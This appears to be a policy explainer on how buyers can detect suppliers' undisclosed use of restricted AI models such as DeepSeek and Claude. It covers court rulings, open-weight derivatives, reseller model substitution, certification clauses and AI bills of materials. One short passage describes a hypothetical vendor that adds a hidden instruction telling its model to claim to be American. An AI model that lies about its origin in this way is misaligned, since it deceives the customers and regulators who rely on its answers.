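# Detecting undisclosed use of restricted AI models in vendor supply chains

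## Restricted AI models and the supply chains that conceal them

A restricted AI model is one that a law, government order or contract forbids for some or all uses. Since late 2025, the United States has restricted several families of models for defence work, and private buyers can write the same restrictions into their contracts. These restrictions bind suppliers as well as the buyer's own staff. Suppliers have their own suppliers, so a company four contracts away from the buyer can use a restricted model for one small part of a job, and nothing in the finished work will show the buyer which model was used.

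Buyers can require suppliers to sign a statement that they do not use the restricted model, test suppliers' systems from outside, demand technical proof from the machines that run the model, or restrict fewer uses so that less needs checking. How effective each option is depends on exactly what the law forbids and what traces a model leaves when it runs.

### Which models, and for what work

Congress put the main ban in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Freshfields, describes a prohibition on using "covered AI" while performing a contract with a defence or intelligence agency. The chief target is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, together with its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The definition also includes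 AI from any company domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under the unmitigated ownership, control or influence of one of those countries. Companies on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or on the list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States are covered too. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that the House Homeland Security Committee notes is on Commerce's Entity List, would qualify by both domicile and listing.

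According to Freshfields, this definition covers technology in which High Flyer indirectly holds a 20% stake, as well as "successor AI" from DeepSeek and its affiliates, a phrase the firm expects to be hard to interpret. A contractor therefore cannot apply the definition by looking for a brand name. Freshfields also tells downstream subcontractors to expect to certify compliance.

Two other measures would extend the idea to civilian government. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would have a federal procurement council list AI systems developed by foreign adversaries, and would bar agencies from buying or using them, with narrow exceptions. The General Services Administration, whose purchasing contracts many other agencies use, went further in a draft contract clause of March 2026. As Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors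 Providing or Using AI* explains, the draft would require contractors to disclose every AI system they use in performing a contract and to use only "American AI systems", with no foreign components. It would also make contractors responsible for any outside company whose AI they rely on.

### The two designations of Anthropic

The other restricted model is Claude, developed by the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk. He relied on two statutes,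 and the courts have since split on them.

One is 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law that Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military networks. It applies to national security systems and defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." such a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, set this designation aside and barred the government from enforcing it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had already appealed against a preliminary injunction, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department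 of War* lists that appeal as still open in October.

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The two rulings differed largely because the statutes are worded differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reading that the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority found that Anthropic's shaping of Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version was enough to meet this definition, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower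 law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, which begins with "sabotage", as describing deliberate and deceptive acts, and thought a company's open enforcement of its contract terms did not belong among them. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with the dissent and warns that ordinary licence terms can now count as a security threat. The two courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found retaliation for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

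As of early December 2026, the FASCSA designation binds contractors and the § 3252 designation does not, but that could change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

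The surviving designation restricts contractors less than the headlines suggested. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's note from July, explains that FASCSA contract clauses restrict a product's use in performing a contract. The clauses also require contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry", the level of checking that procurement rules expect, and to report within three business days if they find covered use. FASCSA can apply across the whole government, but the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic applies only to Pentagon contracts, and the government has acknowledged in court that companies may go on using Claude commercially outside that work. By July, contractors were already receiving requests to certify that they did not use Claude.

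DeepSeek and Claude were restricted for unrelated reasons, but both bans depend on who made the model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A buyer therefore has to establish whose model a supplier is running, and checking that the system behaves well does not show this. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by prime contractors. For the ban to have any effect, however, someone still has to make that inquiry, and the ban leaves it to the contractors.

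### Inference, open weights and derived models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Inference means running the finished model. Software loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, feeds in a text prompt and computes the answer one word fragment at a time. Anyone with the weights, the chips and the software can do this without the developer's involvement.

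Whether the developer is involved in a model's use depends on how it distributes the model. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so an ordinary customer uses a paid account to send text to machines that Anthropic or a cloud partner operates. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own machines.

Downloading a model such as DeepSeek's R1 leaves few records. The weights are free, so an auditor will find no payment to DeepSeek in the company's accounts. The company does pay for chips or rented machines, but that bill looks much the same whichever model it runs. There is also no signed contract with DeepSeek and no customer record. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work provided the copyright notice stays with it.

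There is also no foreign network traffic. The model file is commonly downloaded once from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, an American company, though a colleague could also hand it over on a disk. After that, every prompt and answer can stay on the machine, so a firewall that blocks Chinese addresses has nothing to block. DeepSeek's own app, by contrast, sends the user's text to servers in China, which would show up in network logs.

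The House Homeland Security Committee reports, however, that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which would create a written record of at least those users.

Ordinary use of Claude runs through a paid account, so records exist, but the traffic is domestic and the account may belong to a firm the buyer has never heard of. Anthropic, the developer, may not be able to help. According to Judge Lin's order, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and has no direct view of how the department uses the model.

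Open weights add a further difficulty because anyone who has the file can change it. A derived model is made by altering another model, usually through further training on new examples, merging (combining the weights of two or more models, such as by averaging them) or compression (storing each weight less precisely). Compressing a model with 70 billion weights from two bytes per weight to half a byte shrinks it from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, small enough for a single high-end chip. Each method produces a file with different contents, which its maker can give any name.

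In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raise concerns about models that companies download once, adapt, rename and build into other products without disclosing the origin. The committees argue that tracing these derived models is far harder than finding a piece of telecoms equipment on a tower. They also found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Both chairmen want tighter rules. Their evidence from companies came largely from document requests and briefings involving three firms, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, so it is better evidence that such use exists than of how common it is.

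Some derived models are hard to classify even when everyone is open about their origins. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese government censorship and published the result as R1 1776. Around the same time, DeepSeek published versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that it had trained further on R1's answers. A ban on AI developed by DeepSeek clearly covers the retrained Llama models, even though Meta developed the originals, but it is less clear whether the ban covers R1 1776.

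### One chain, five parties

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a defence agency hires a prime contractor to manage maintenance records for its vehicles. The prime contractor hires a software subcontractor to build the records system. Mechanics write more long inspection reports than anyone wants to read, so the subcontractor subscribes to a vendor's online service that summarises forty pages in a paragraph. The vendor owns no suitable chips, so it sends the text to an inference host, the company whose machines run the model, and pays by the amount of text processed.

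A supplier's tier is its distance from the buyer. The prime contractor, which sells to the agency, is tier one, and the host, at the far end of the chain, is tier four.

| Party | Tier | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency | Buyer | The summaries, and whatever the prime contractor tells it | The names of the vendor and the host |
| Prime contractor | One | The subcontractor's software, invoices and answers to questions | What happens to the text after it reaches the vendor |
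| Software subcontractor | Two | The reports it sends, the summaries that return, any model name the vendor attaches | Whether that name is true |
| Document-summarising vendor | Three | Its account with the host and the model it ordered | Which file the host actually loaded |
| Inference host | Four | The weights, the machines and the software on them | Who the final customer is, and that a defence ban applies |

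The agency knows about the ban but cannot see which model is running. That is visible to the host, which has probably never heard of the agency. Each company between them has only part of the information and a commercial reason to keep some of it private. For example, a vendor that charges for its "proprietary summarising engine" may not want customers to learn that the engine is a free download.

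The last two rows also depend on what the vendor buys. If the vendor chooses a model from the host's catalogue, the host loads the weights and the vendor relies on the catalogue to identify the model. If the vendor rents bare machines and loads the weights itself, it knows exactly which model is running, but the host may not.

Contracts alone do not close the gap. Each contract binds only the two parties that sign it, so the agency can demand nothing directly from the vendor or the host. It can only require the prime contractor to put a term into its subcontract and to make the subcontractor do the same with its own suppliers. Such a term, called a flow-down clause, works as long as each buyer along the chain can dictate terms. A subcontractor that signed up for the summarising service on a web page accepted the vendor's standard conditions, and a small customer that asks for a special clause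 about AI models may not get one.

### Kinds of use

Suppliers can use a restricted model in three ways. The model may be part of the delivered product, as when the agency's records system calls the summariser and a DeepSeek model writes the summary. A supplier may also use it to perform the contract, as when an engineer at the software subcontractor has Claude write part of the records system, and the agency receives code that contains no model. Or a supplier may use it for unrelated business, such as writing the vendor's advertising copy.

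The rules differ in which of these uses they cover. FASCSA clauses and the "covered AI" ban both apply to the performance of a contract, which includes the engineer as well as the summariser. The regulation under § 3252 is narrower. It covers equipment whose use a contract requires, outright or to a significant extent, and excludes anything a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". At the other extreme, Hegseth said in his first public announcement, on 27 February, that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even for advertising copy. Judge Lin found that he had no authority to order that.

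Some uses are hard to categorize. Mayer Brown advises contractors to keep a separate count of business systems that indirectly support federal work. One example might be a subcontractor's scheduling software, which is not part of the product but is not clearly unrelated to the contract either. Uncertainty about how many of these systems a ban should cover is a large part of the case for restricting fewer uses.

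How a vendor uses a model affects detection at least as much as which model it uses. If a summariser is built into the product, a suspicious buyer can send it text and study the replies. If the vendor used a model to write code months ago, the buyer can examine only the code. Unrelated use complicates detection because it is lawful but still leaves evidence. An Anthropic invoice in the vendor's accounts looks the same whether the marketing staff or the defence team used the model.

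### Kinds of supplier

Suppose the model behind the summaries is a retrained DeepSeek, which the host lists in its catalogue as "Summary Pro". The vendor may not know this. It asked the host what the model was and accepted a plausible answer. If the subcontractor then asks the vendor to certify that it uses no restricted model, the vendor will sign a false statement in good faith.

Another vendor will also sign without checking. It has noticed that Summary Pro costs a fraction of what competing products do, and it could ask why, but the price suits it and nobody has insisted.

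A vendor that conceals its use of a restricted model does not need the catalogue. It downloads the weights itself, removes the model's name from its service's replies, and adds a hidden instruction telling the model to claim to be American if anyone asks.

The agency cannot tell these three vendors apart, because each delivers a good summary and a signed form. But each requires a different remedy. The vendor that does not know needs better information, such as an accurate catalogue from the host. The vendor that does not look needs a reason to start, most obviously liability. Freshfields expects "covered AI" certifications to expose contractors to the False Claims Act, the law under which the US government recovers money from companies that deceive it. If the vendor is concealing the model, asking again is useless, and the buyer needs evidence that does not depend on the vendor's word.

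All three can occur in a single chain. If the vendor at tier three lies, the software subcontractor may believe it, and the prime contractor may believe the subcontractor. The prime contractor, at tier one, would then give the agency a false statement in good faith.

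## How undisclosed models have come to light

The vehicle-records chain is invented, but real companies have sold products built on models they did not name. No customer's compliance check uncovered the model in any of the publicly known cases.

### Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Cursor then had over a million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to *Cursor Ships Composer 2*. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the model's improvement to its "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an already trained model another long round of general training, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, though the post did not name one.

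VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer who posts as Fynn identified the underlying model within hours. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that intercepted and recorded the requests Cursor sent from the programmer's computer to the machines running the model. The requests contained a model identifier that included the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

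Fynn was lucky that the interception worked, because Composer 1.5, the previous version, had blocked it, and Anysphere soon blocked it again. The identifier was also just a label. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, and if Anysphere had done that, the intercepted request would not have revealed the model's origin. The company's own admission settled the matter. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, confirmed the Kimi connection within hours, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving it out had been a mistake.

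Later that month the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and explained the choice. The team had compared candidate models on coding knowledge, on how well they predicted Anysphere's own code and on how efficiently they ran. Rush publicly thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Anysphere also said on Cursor's website that the next version, Composer 2.5, was based on Kimi K2.5.

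Moonshot did not object. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, it said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. So both Moonshot and Anysphere knew that Cursor used Kimi, and only the customers did not.

Some of those customers might now have a legal problem, because the defence ban on "covered AI" extends to any developer domiciled in China. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, and the rest from Anysphere's own training. As with R1 1776, it is unclear whether the ban covers such a model. A subcontractor whose programmers used Composer 2 on launch day could not have known to ask, because the Kimi base had not yet been disclosed.

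An older case involved different evidence. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and presented it as their own work built on Meta's Llama 3. People who compared the files noticed that the code and settings closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese developers then pointed out that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill they had taught their own model from scans they had never released. The two students apologised, and the team withdrew the model. Outsiders could compare the files only because the team had published them, which a vendor that sells answers over the internet does not do.

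### What the House committees learned

The two House committees whose findings appeared in November 2026 had more power to ask questions than Fynn, but they too started from public information. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) traces the Airbnb inquiry to a remark by its chief executive, Brian Chesky, that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, states that the letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by one of the company's founders. Anysphere's use of Kimi was already notorious. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the April letters to Airbnb and Anysphere asked for details of the Chinese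 models they used, why they chose them and any communications with the models' makers.

The answers included details about the scale of use that no outsider could have compiled. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. At DoorDash, engineers had tried or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families into what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash thought it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

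Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' conclusion that spending figures can therefore show little about how widely companies use these models. Computing bills are also a poor guide because models are cheap to run. At Composer 2's launch price of 50 cents per million word fragments read, $5,000 would cover ten billion fragments, or several hundred thousand forty-page inspection reports. The summarising vendor in the hypothetical chain could process every report the agency sent it and stay below DoorDash's threshold.

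DoorDash's figure shows that a large company can count its models when someone insists. But the count comes from DoorDash's written response and briefing, so it includes only the models that DoorDash knew about and chose to report. The committees also reviewed the companies' internal records, which an ordinary customer could not demand.

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, were not breaking a ban. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three had broken a law. In their letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) described theft by Chinese laboratories, not by the American users of their models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees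 Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) records that the chairmen, in writing to DoorDash, acknowledged ordinary business reasons for choosing these models, including lower costs and easier customisation. Political pressure may still change behaviour without a ban. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026) notes that it has set no timetable.

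### Resellers that claim to sell official models

Anysphere left out a model's name, but a seller can also give the wrong name, advertising one model and running another. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute, looked for this in an audit of what they call shadow APIs (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Real Money, Fake Models*). An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A shadow API is an unofficial reseller that offers well-known models in countries where their developers do not sell them. It uses its own accounts with the developers, if it has any, and does not document where customers' requests go.

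To find these services, the team examined code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for those APIs' web addresses, checked the matching projects for new addresses, and repeated the process until it found no more. It found 17 services in all, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed before the team wrote up its results.

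The team chose three of the services for closer testing, partly because they were popular, and tested eight models at each, all advertised as coming from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. The main test of these 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one reseller) was fingerprinting, which compares a system's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but not closely.

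Most of the failures would not matter to a ban based on who made the model. In seven of the eleven, the best match came from the same developer, as when requests for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other four crossed from one developer to another:

| Advertised model | Best match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 1 |
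| DeepSeek-Chat (DeepSeek) | Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 1 |

So at three endpoints out of 24, a customer who paid for an American model received answers that best matched a Chinese one.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a fingerprint match supports but does not prove a conclusion about which model is running, and that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended. In their tests, the two supposed GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only about two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition test. A model with nine billion parameters should have done far worse. The resellers may have sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

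Random error probably does not account for all eleven failures. The team set up six test endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The fingerprint wrongly flagged 3% of checks on the first group and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce about one false alarm. However, a reseller's real system may cause errors that the six test endpoints did not.

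Customers would have had trouble spotting any of this from quality or price. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, yet they answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The team guesses that the resellers ran the genuine model but cut back its reasoning to save money. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price for the "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B, so a vendor watching for suspiciously low prices would have missed it.

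The buyers in this case were academics, many of whom had published their results in peer-reviewed venues. The auditors found the resellers through those academics' code, not through a complaint about a substituted model. The audit did not cover Claude, but the same arrangement could hide its use in a supply chain. Anthropic would see the reseller's account, and the supplier's books would show a payment to the reseller rather than Anthropic.

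### Why known cases do not give a rate

All of these investigators had direct access to their sources of evidence. Fynn could watch Cursor's traffic, the people who exposed Llama3-V could download its files, the committees could question the companies, and the CISPA team could send questions straight to the resellers. The defence agency at the top of the chain, by contrast, has to start with a finished piece of work and trace it back through several contracts to an unknown host.

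Buyers' checks may work better than the public cases suggest. Most of Cursor's customers had no legal reason to care about Kimi, so they may never have checked for it. Successful checks may also stay private. A contractor that finds Claude in its defence work has to report it to the government, but it has no reason to tell the press and may quietly replace the supplier.

The number of known cases is just as hard to interpret. Five known vendors would imply a total of ten if outsiders catch half of all concealed models, or five hundred if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody knows the catch rate, and it is bound to be lower for careful vendors. Composer 2 came to light through a readable label in a popular product that anyone could inspect. A small vendor with a renamed model and a dozen business customers is much less likely to be caught.

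None of the figures from these investigations measures how common undisclosed use is among vendors. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from the leading site for open models, but a single download may lead to many uses or none. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, calls adoption inherently hard to measure. The 21 projects out of 92 that used a shadow API were academic projects with published code. The 45.83% applies to 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and Zhang and colleagues decline to extend it even to the other 14 services they found.

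The bias can also make concealment look more common among defence suppliers than it is. Unofficial resellers are an obvious place to look for substitution, and a defence supplier that buys directly from a large cloud company may be much less likely to receive the wrong model. Estimating how common concealment is among defence suppliers would require choosing suppliers at random and inspecting the machines that run their models, including machines that belong to other companies, which none of these investigations attempted.

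## The case for supplier certification and model inventories

The defence agency cannot inspect the machines that write its summaries, but someone in the supply chain chose the model and probably knows which one it is. Certification is a way to ask that person. Each company asks its own suppliers for a statement, signed by a person, that they do not use a restricted model, and the answers are passed back up the chain to the agency.

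Asking suppliers which models they use has advantages over testing their systems from outside. An engineer who ordered a model can name it in a minute, while the CISPA auditors had to infer it from a system's answers and could be wrong. DoorDash listed 25 Chinese model families once the House committees insisted. A written question also covers uses that testing can't detect. If a programmer had Claude write part of a records system last spring, the finished code may hold no trace of it, but the programmer will remember. The buyer mainly has to add a paragraph to the contract. If a supplier then lies in writing, the government has grounds for a lawsuit that it wouldn't have if it had never asked.

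### The federal clauses

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, has had terms of this kind since December 2023. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2023) implemented the 2018 supply chain act, FASCSA, through three contract clauses. These apply to any supplier or product that the government excludes.

Federal orders now apply to two AI developers. Defence contracts follow the Pentagon's orders, including the one against Anthropic, while other contracts follow those of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has excluded DeepSeek from the civilian agencies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the DeepSeek order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official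 notice, dates the order to 24 July, three months before its publication. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase probably includes retrained versions of DeepSeek such as R1 1776 and, read literally, might include software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls these third-party uses a major challenge to track.

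To see how the clauses work, suppose that the summarising vendor in the vehicle-records chain built its service on Claude.

The prime contractor's duties start when it bids. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Representation and Disclosures* (2023), or FAR 52.204-29, a bidder represents, simply by submitting an offer, that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and does not propose to provide or use anything that an order prohibits. A bidder that cannot truthfully say this must disclose the product, its source, the vendor that supplied it and the reason for using it. The government can then consider a waiver or award the contract to another bidder.

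FAR 52.204-28 covers large framework contracts, under which many agencies place their own orders. According to *Interim Rule Requires Contractors to Secure Supply Chains*, a law firm's alert, the clause is for cases where the government applies exclusions order by order. A ban can then apply to the contractor's work for one agency but not for another.

After the award, the main clause applies. FAR 52.204-30, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023), forbids the contractor to provide or use an excluded product in performing the contract. The contractor must search SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, for new orders at least once every three months, and make another reasonable inquiry if a new order could affect its supply chain. These duties matter for contracts that predate an order, as many did when the Pentagon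 designated Anthropic in March 2026. A new order prohibits use under an existing contract only after the government modifies the contract, but the contractor must look for the product and report it in the meantime.

A contractor must report covered use within three business days of finding it or hearing of it from a subcontractor at any tier. The report must identify the contract, the product, its source and the vendor. Within another ten business days, the contractor must describe what it had done to prevent the use and what it will do in future. The required details include the brand and the "model number", which in the regulation means a manufacturer's part number. A part number suits a router better than a language model, and the report has no field for the model that a product was derived from.

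Finally, the contractor must include "the substance of this clause" in all its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial products and services. In principle, this covers the vendor's online subscription and the company hosting it. The subcontracts don't have to include the requirement to search every three months, so companies further down the supply chain may learn of a new order only if a customer tells them.

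If everything works, the vendor reads the clause, recognises that its service runs on Claude and tells the software subcontractor. The subcontractor tells the prime contractor, which then has three business days to tell the agency. The agency thus learns, without any testing, which model a company two contracts beyond its own supplier was using.

### How far a reasonable inquiry goes

The FAR defines a reasonable inquiry as one "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about excluded products and sources. The inquiry need not include an internal or outside audit. A prime contractor can therefore search only its purchase records, software lists and correspondence with suppliers. It can also confine the search to work on the contract. The National Law Review contrasts this with the federal ban on Huawei equipment, which covers use more broadly.

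The low standard makes certification affordable for small firms. It also means that the prime contractor can do everything the regulation requires and find nothing, because nothing in its possession shows what the vendor at tier three is running. Its statement to the agency would then be true but uninformative. Almost all the useful information has to come from lower-tier suppliers that received the clause, understood it and made their own inquiries.

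This can weaken quickly. There are four contracts between the agency and the host. If each had a 90% chance (a made-up figure) of containing the clause and producing a careful answer, and the chances were independent, the agency would get a sound answer about the host only about two-thirds of the time. The weakest contract is probably the subcontractor's subscription to the summarising service, which it took out on the vendor's standard terms.

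### Disclosing models that nobody has banned

The FASCSA clauses cover only excluded products. A supplier could instead routinely name the models it uses, and the buyer could check them against current bans. The General Services Administration's (GSA) draft clause of March 2026 would have required contractors to disclose every AI system used in performing a contract.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. It changed the title from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The law firm PilieroMazza explains that the new version applies only to GSA contracts in which a language model will process government data, but that the duties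 on those contractors are more detailed and easier to enforce. In a GSA version of the vehicle-records contract, the summarising service would probably be covered because it reads the agency's inspection reports, while a programmer's use of Claude to write code probably would not be if Claude saw no government data.

The clause was still a proposal in July, according to another law firm, Parker Poe (2026). Comments were due by 3 August, and GSA had indicated that it might adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a deviation from its existing regulation, or both.

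A related duty already applies to civilian agencies. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 to keep ideologically biased language models out of government. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that agencies must ask vendors for basic documents about a model, such as a summary of how its developer trained it. They may also ask about training or development outside the United States and about third-party changes to the model. Answers to those optional questions would often reveal a Chinese base model.

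The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. It directs agencies to consider that a vendor's place in the supply chain affects how much it can disclose. A reseller, for example, may not have the developer's documents.

### What a false answer can cost

Two federal laws give these statements legal force. The False Statements Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to lie knowingly and wilfully about something material in a federal matter. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or knowingly causes someone else to submit one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The summarising vendor could therefore be liable for the prime contractor's invoice even if it never billed the agency itself.

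The effect on a vendor depends on what it knows. A vendor that believed the host's account of Summary Pro has made an honest mistake, which neither law punishes. A vendor that chose not to ask faces more legal risk, because "knowingly" in the False Claims Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A signed form may change this vendor's behaviour, since a lawyer who reads it will want to know which model the catalogue name refers to. A vendor that deliberately hides the model risks liability under both laws, but only if someone finds out.

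The False Claims Act also gives people a financial reason to report fraud. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Disguising a model takes engineers, and any of them could report it. A signed certification doesn't show which model a supplier uses, but if it is false, an employee who knows the truth can report the false statement. This is perhaps the best argument for certification when a supplier is dishonest.

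A court will also ask whether the falsehood was material, roughly meaning that it could have affected the government's decision to pay. Crowell & Moring report that M-26-04 tells agencies to identify which requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". If an agency used the same words to describe a ban on a model, a supplier would find it harder to argue later that the model's identity was a technicality.

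### What an AI bill of materials records

A company's statement that it uses no restricted models is only as reliable as its knowledge of the models it uses. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a product. It grew out of the software bill of materials, which lets a company look up which of its products contain a component with a known flaw.

The two main formats for model inventories are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has an AIPackage record type with fields such as `typeOfModel`, `informationAboutTraining`, `limitation` and `energyConsumption`. CycloneDX lists a model as a component of the type `machine-learning-model` and can attach a `modelCard` that covers its design, test results and intended uses. The fields that would help a buyer enforce a ban are those that identify who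 made the model, which model it came from and which exact file is in use. Many of the others were designed for engineers and safety reviewers.

The table gives a sample entry for the summarising vendor, assuming Summary Pro is a retrained DeepSeek R1. One column shows what an honest vendor could fill in from the host's catalogue, and the other shows what an honest host could add. The field names are real, though the details are invented.

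| Information | CycloneDX field | SPDX field or relationship | Vendor's entry | Host's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `name` | `name` | Summary Pro | Summary Pro |
| Version | `version` | `packageVersion` | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Supplier | `supplier` | `suppliedBy` | The host | The host |
| Maker | `manufacturer` | `originatedBy` | Unknown | The host |
| Parent model | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` | Unknown | DeepSeek R1 |
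| Training data | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | `trainedOn` | Unknown | 40,000 summaries of engineering reports |
| Licence | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense` | Host's terms of service | MIT |
| Digest of the file | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | None, as the vendor has no file | SHA-256: 4be1…c07a |

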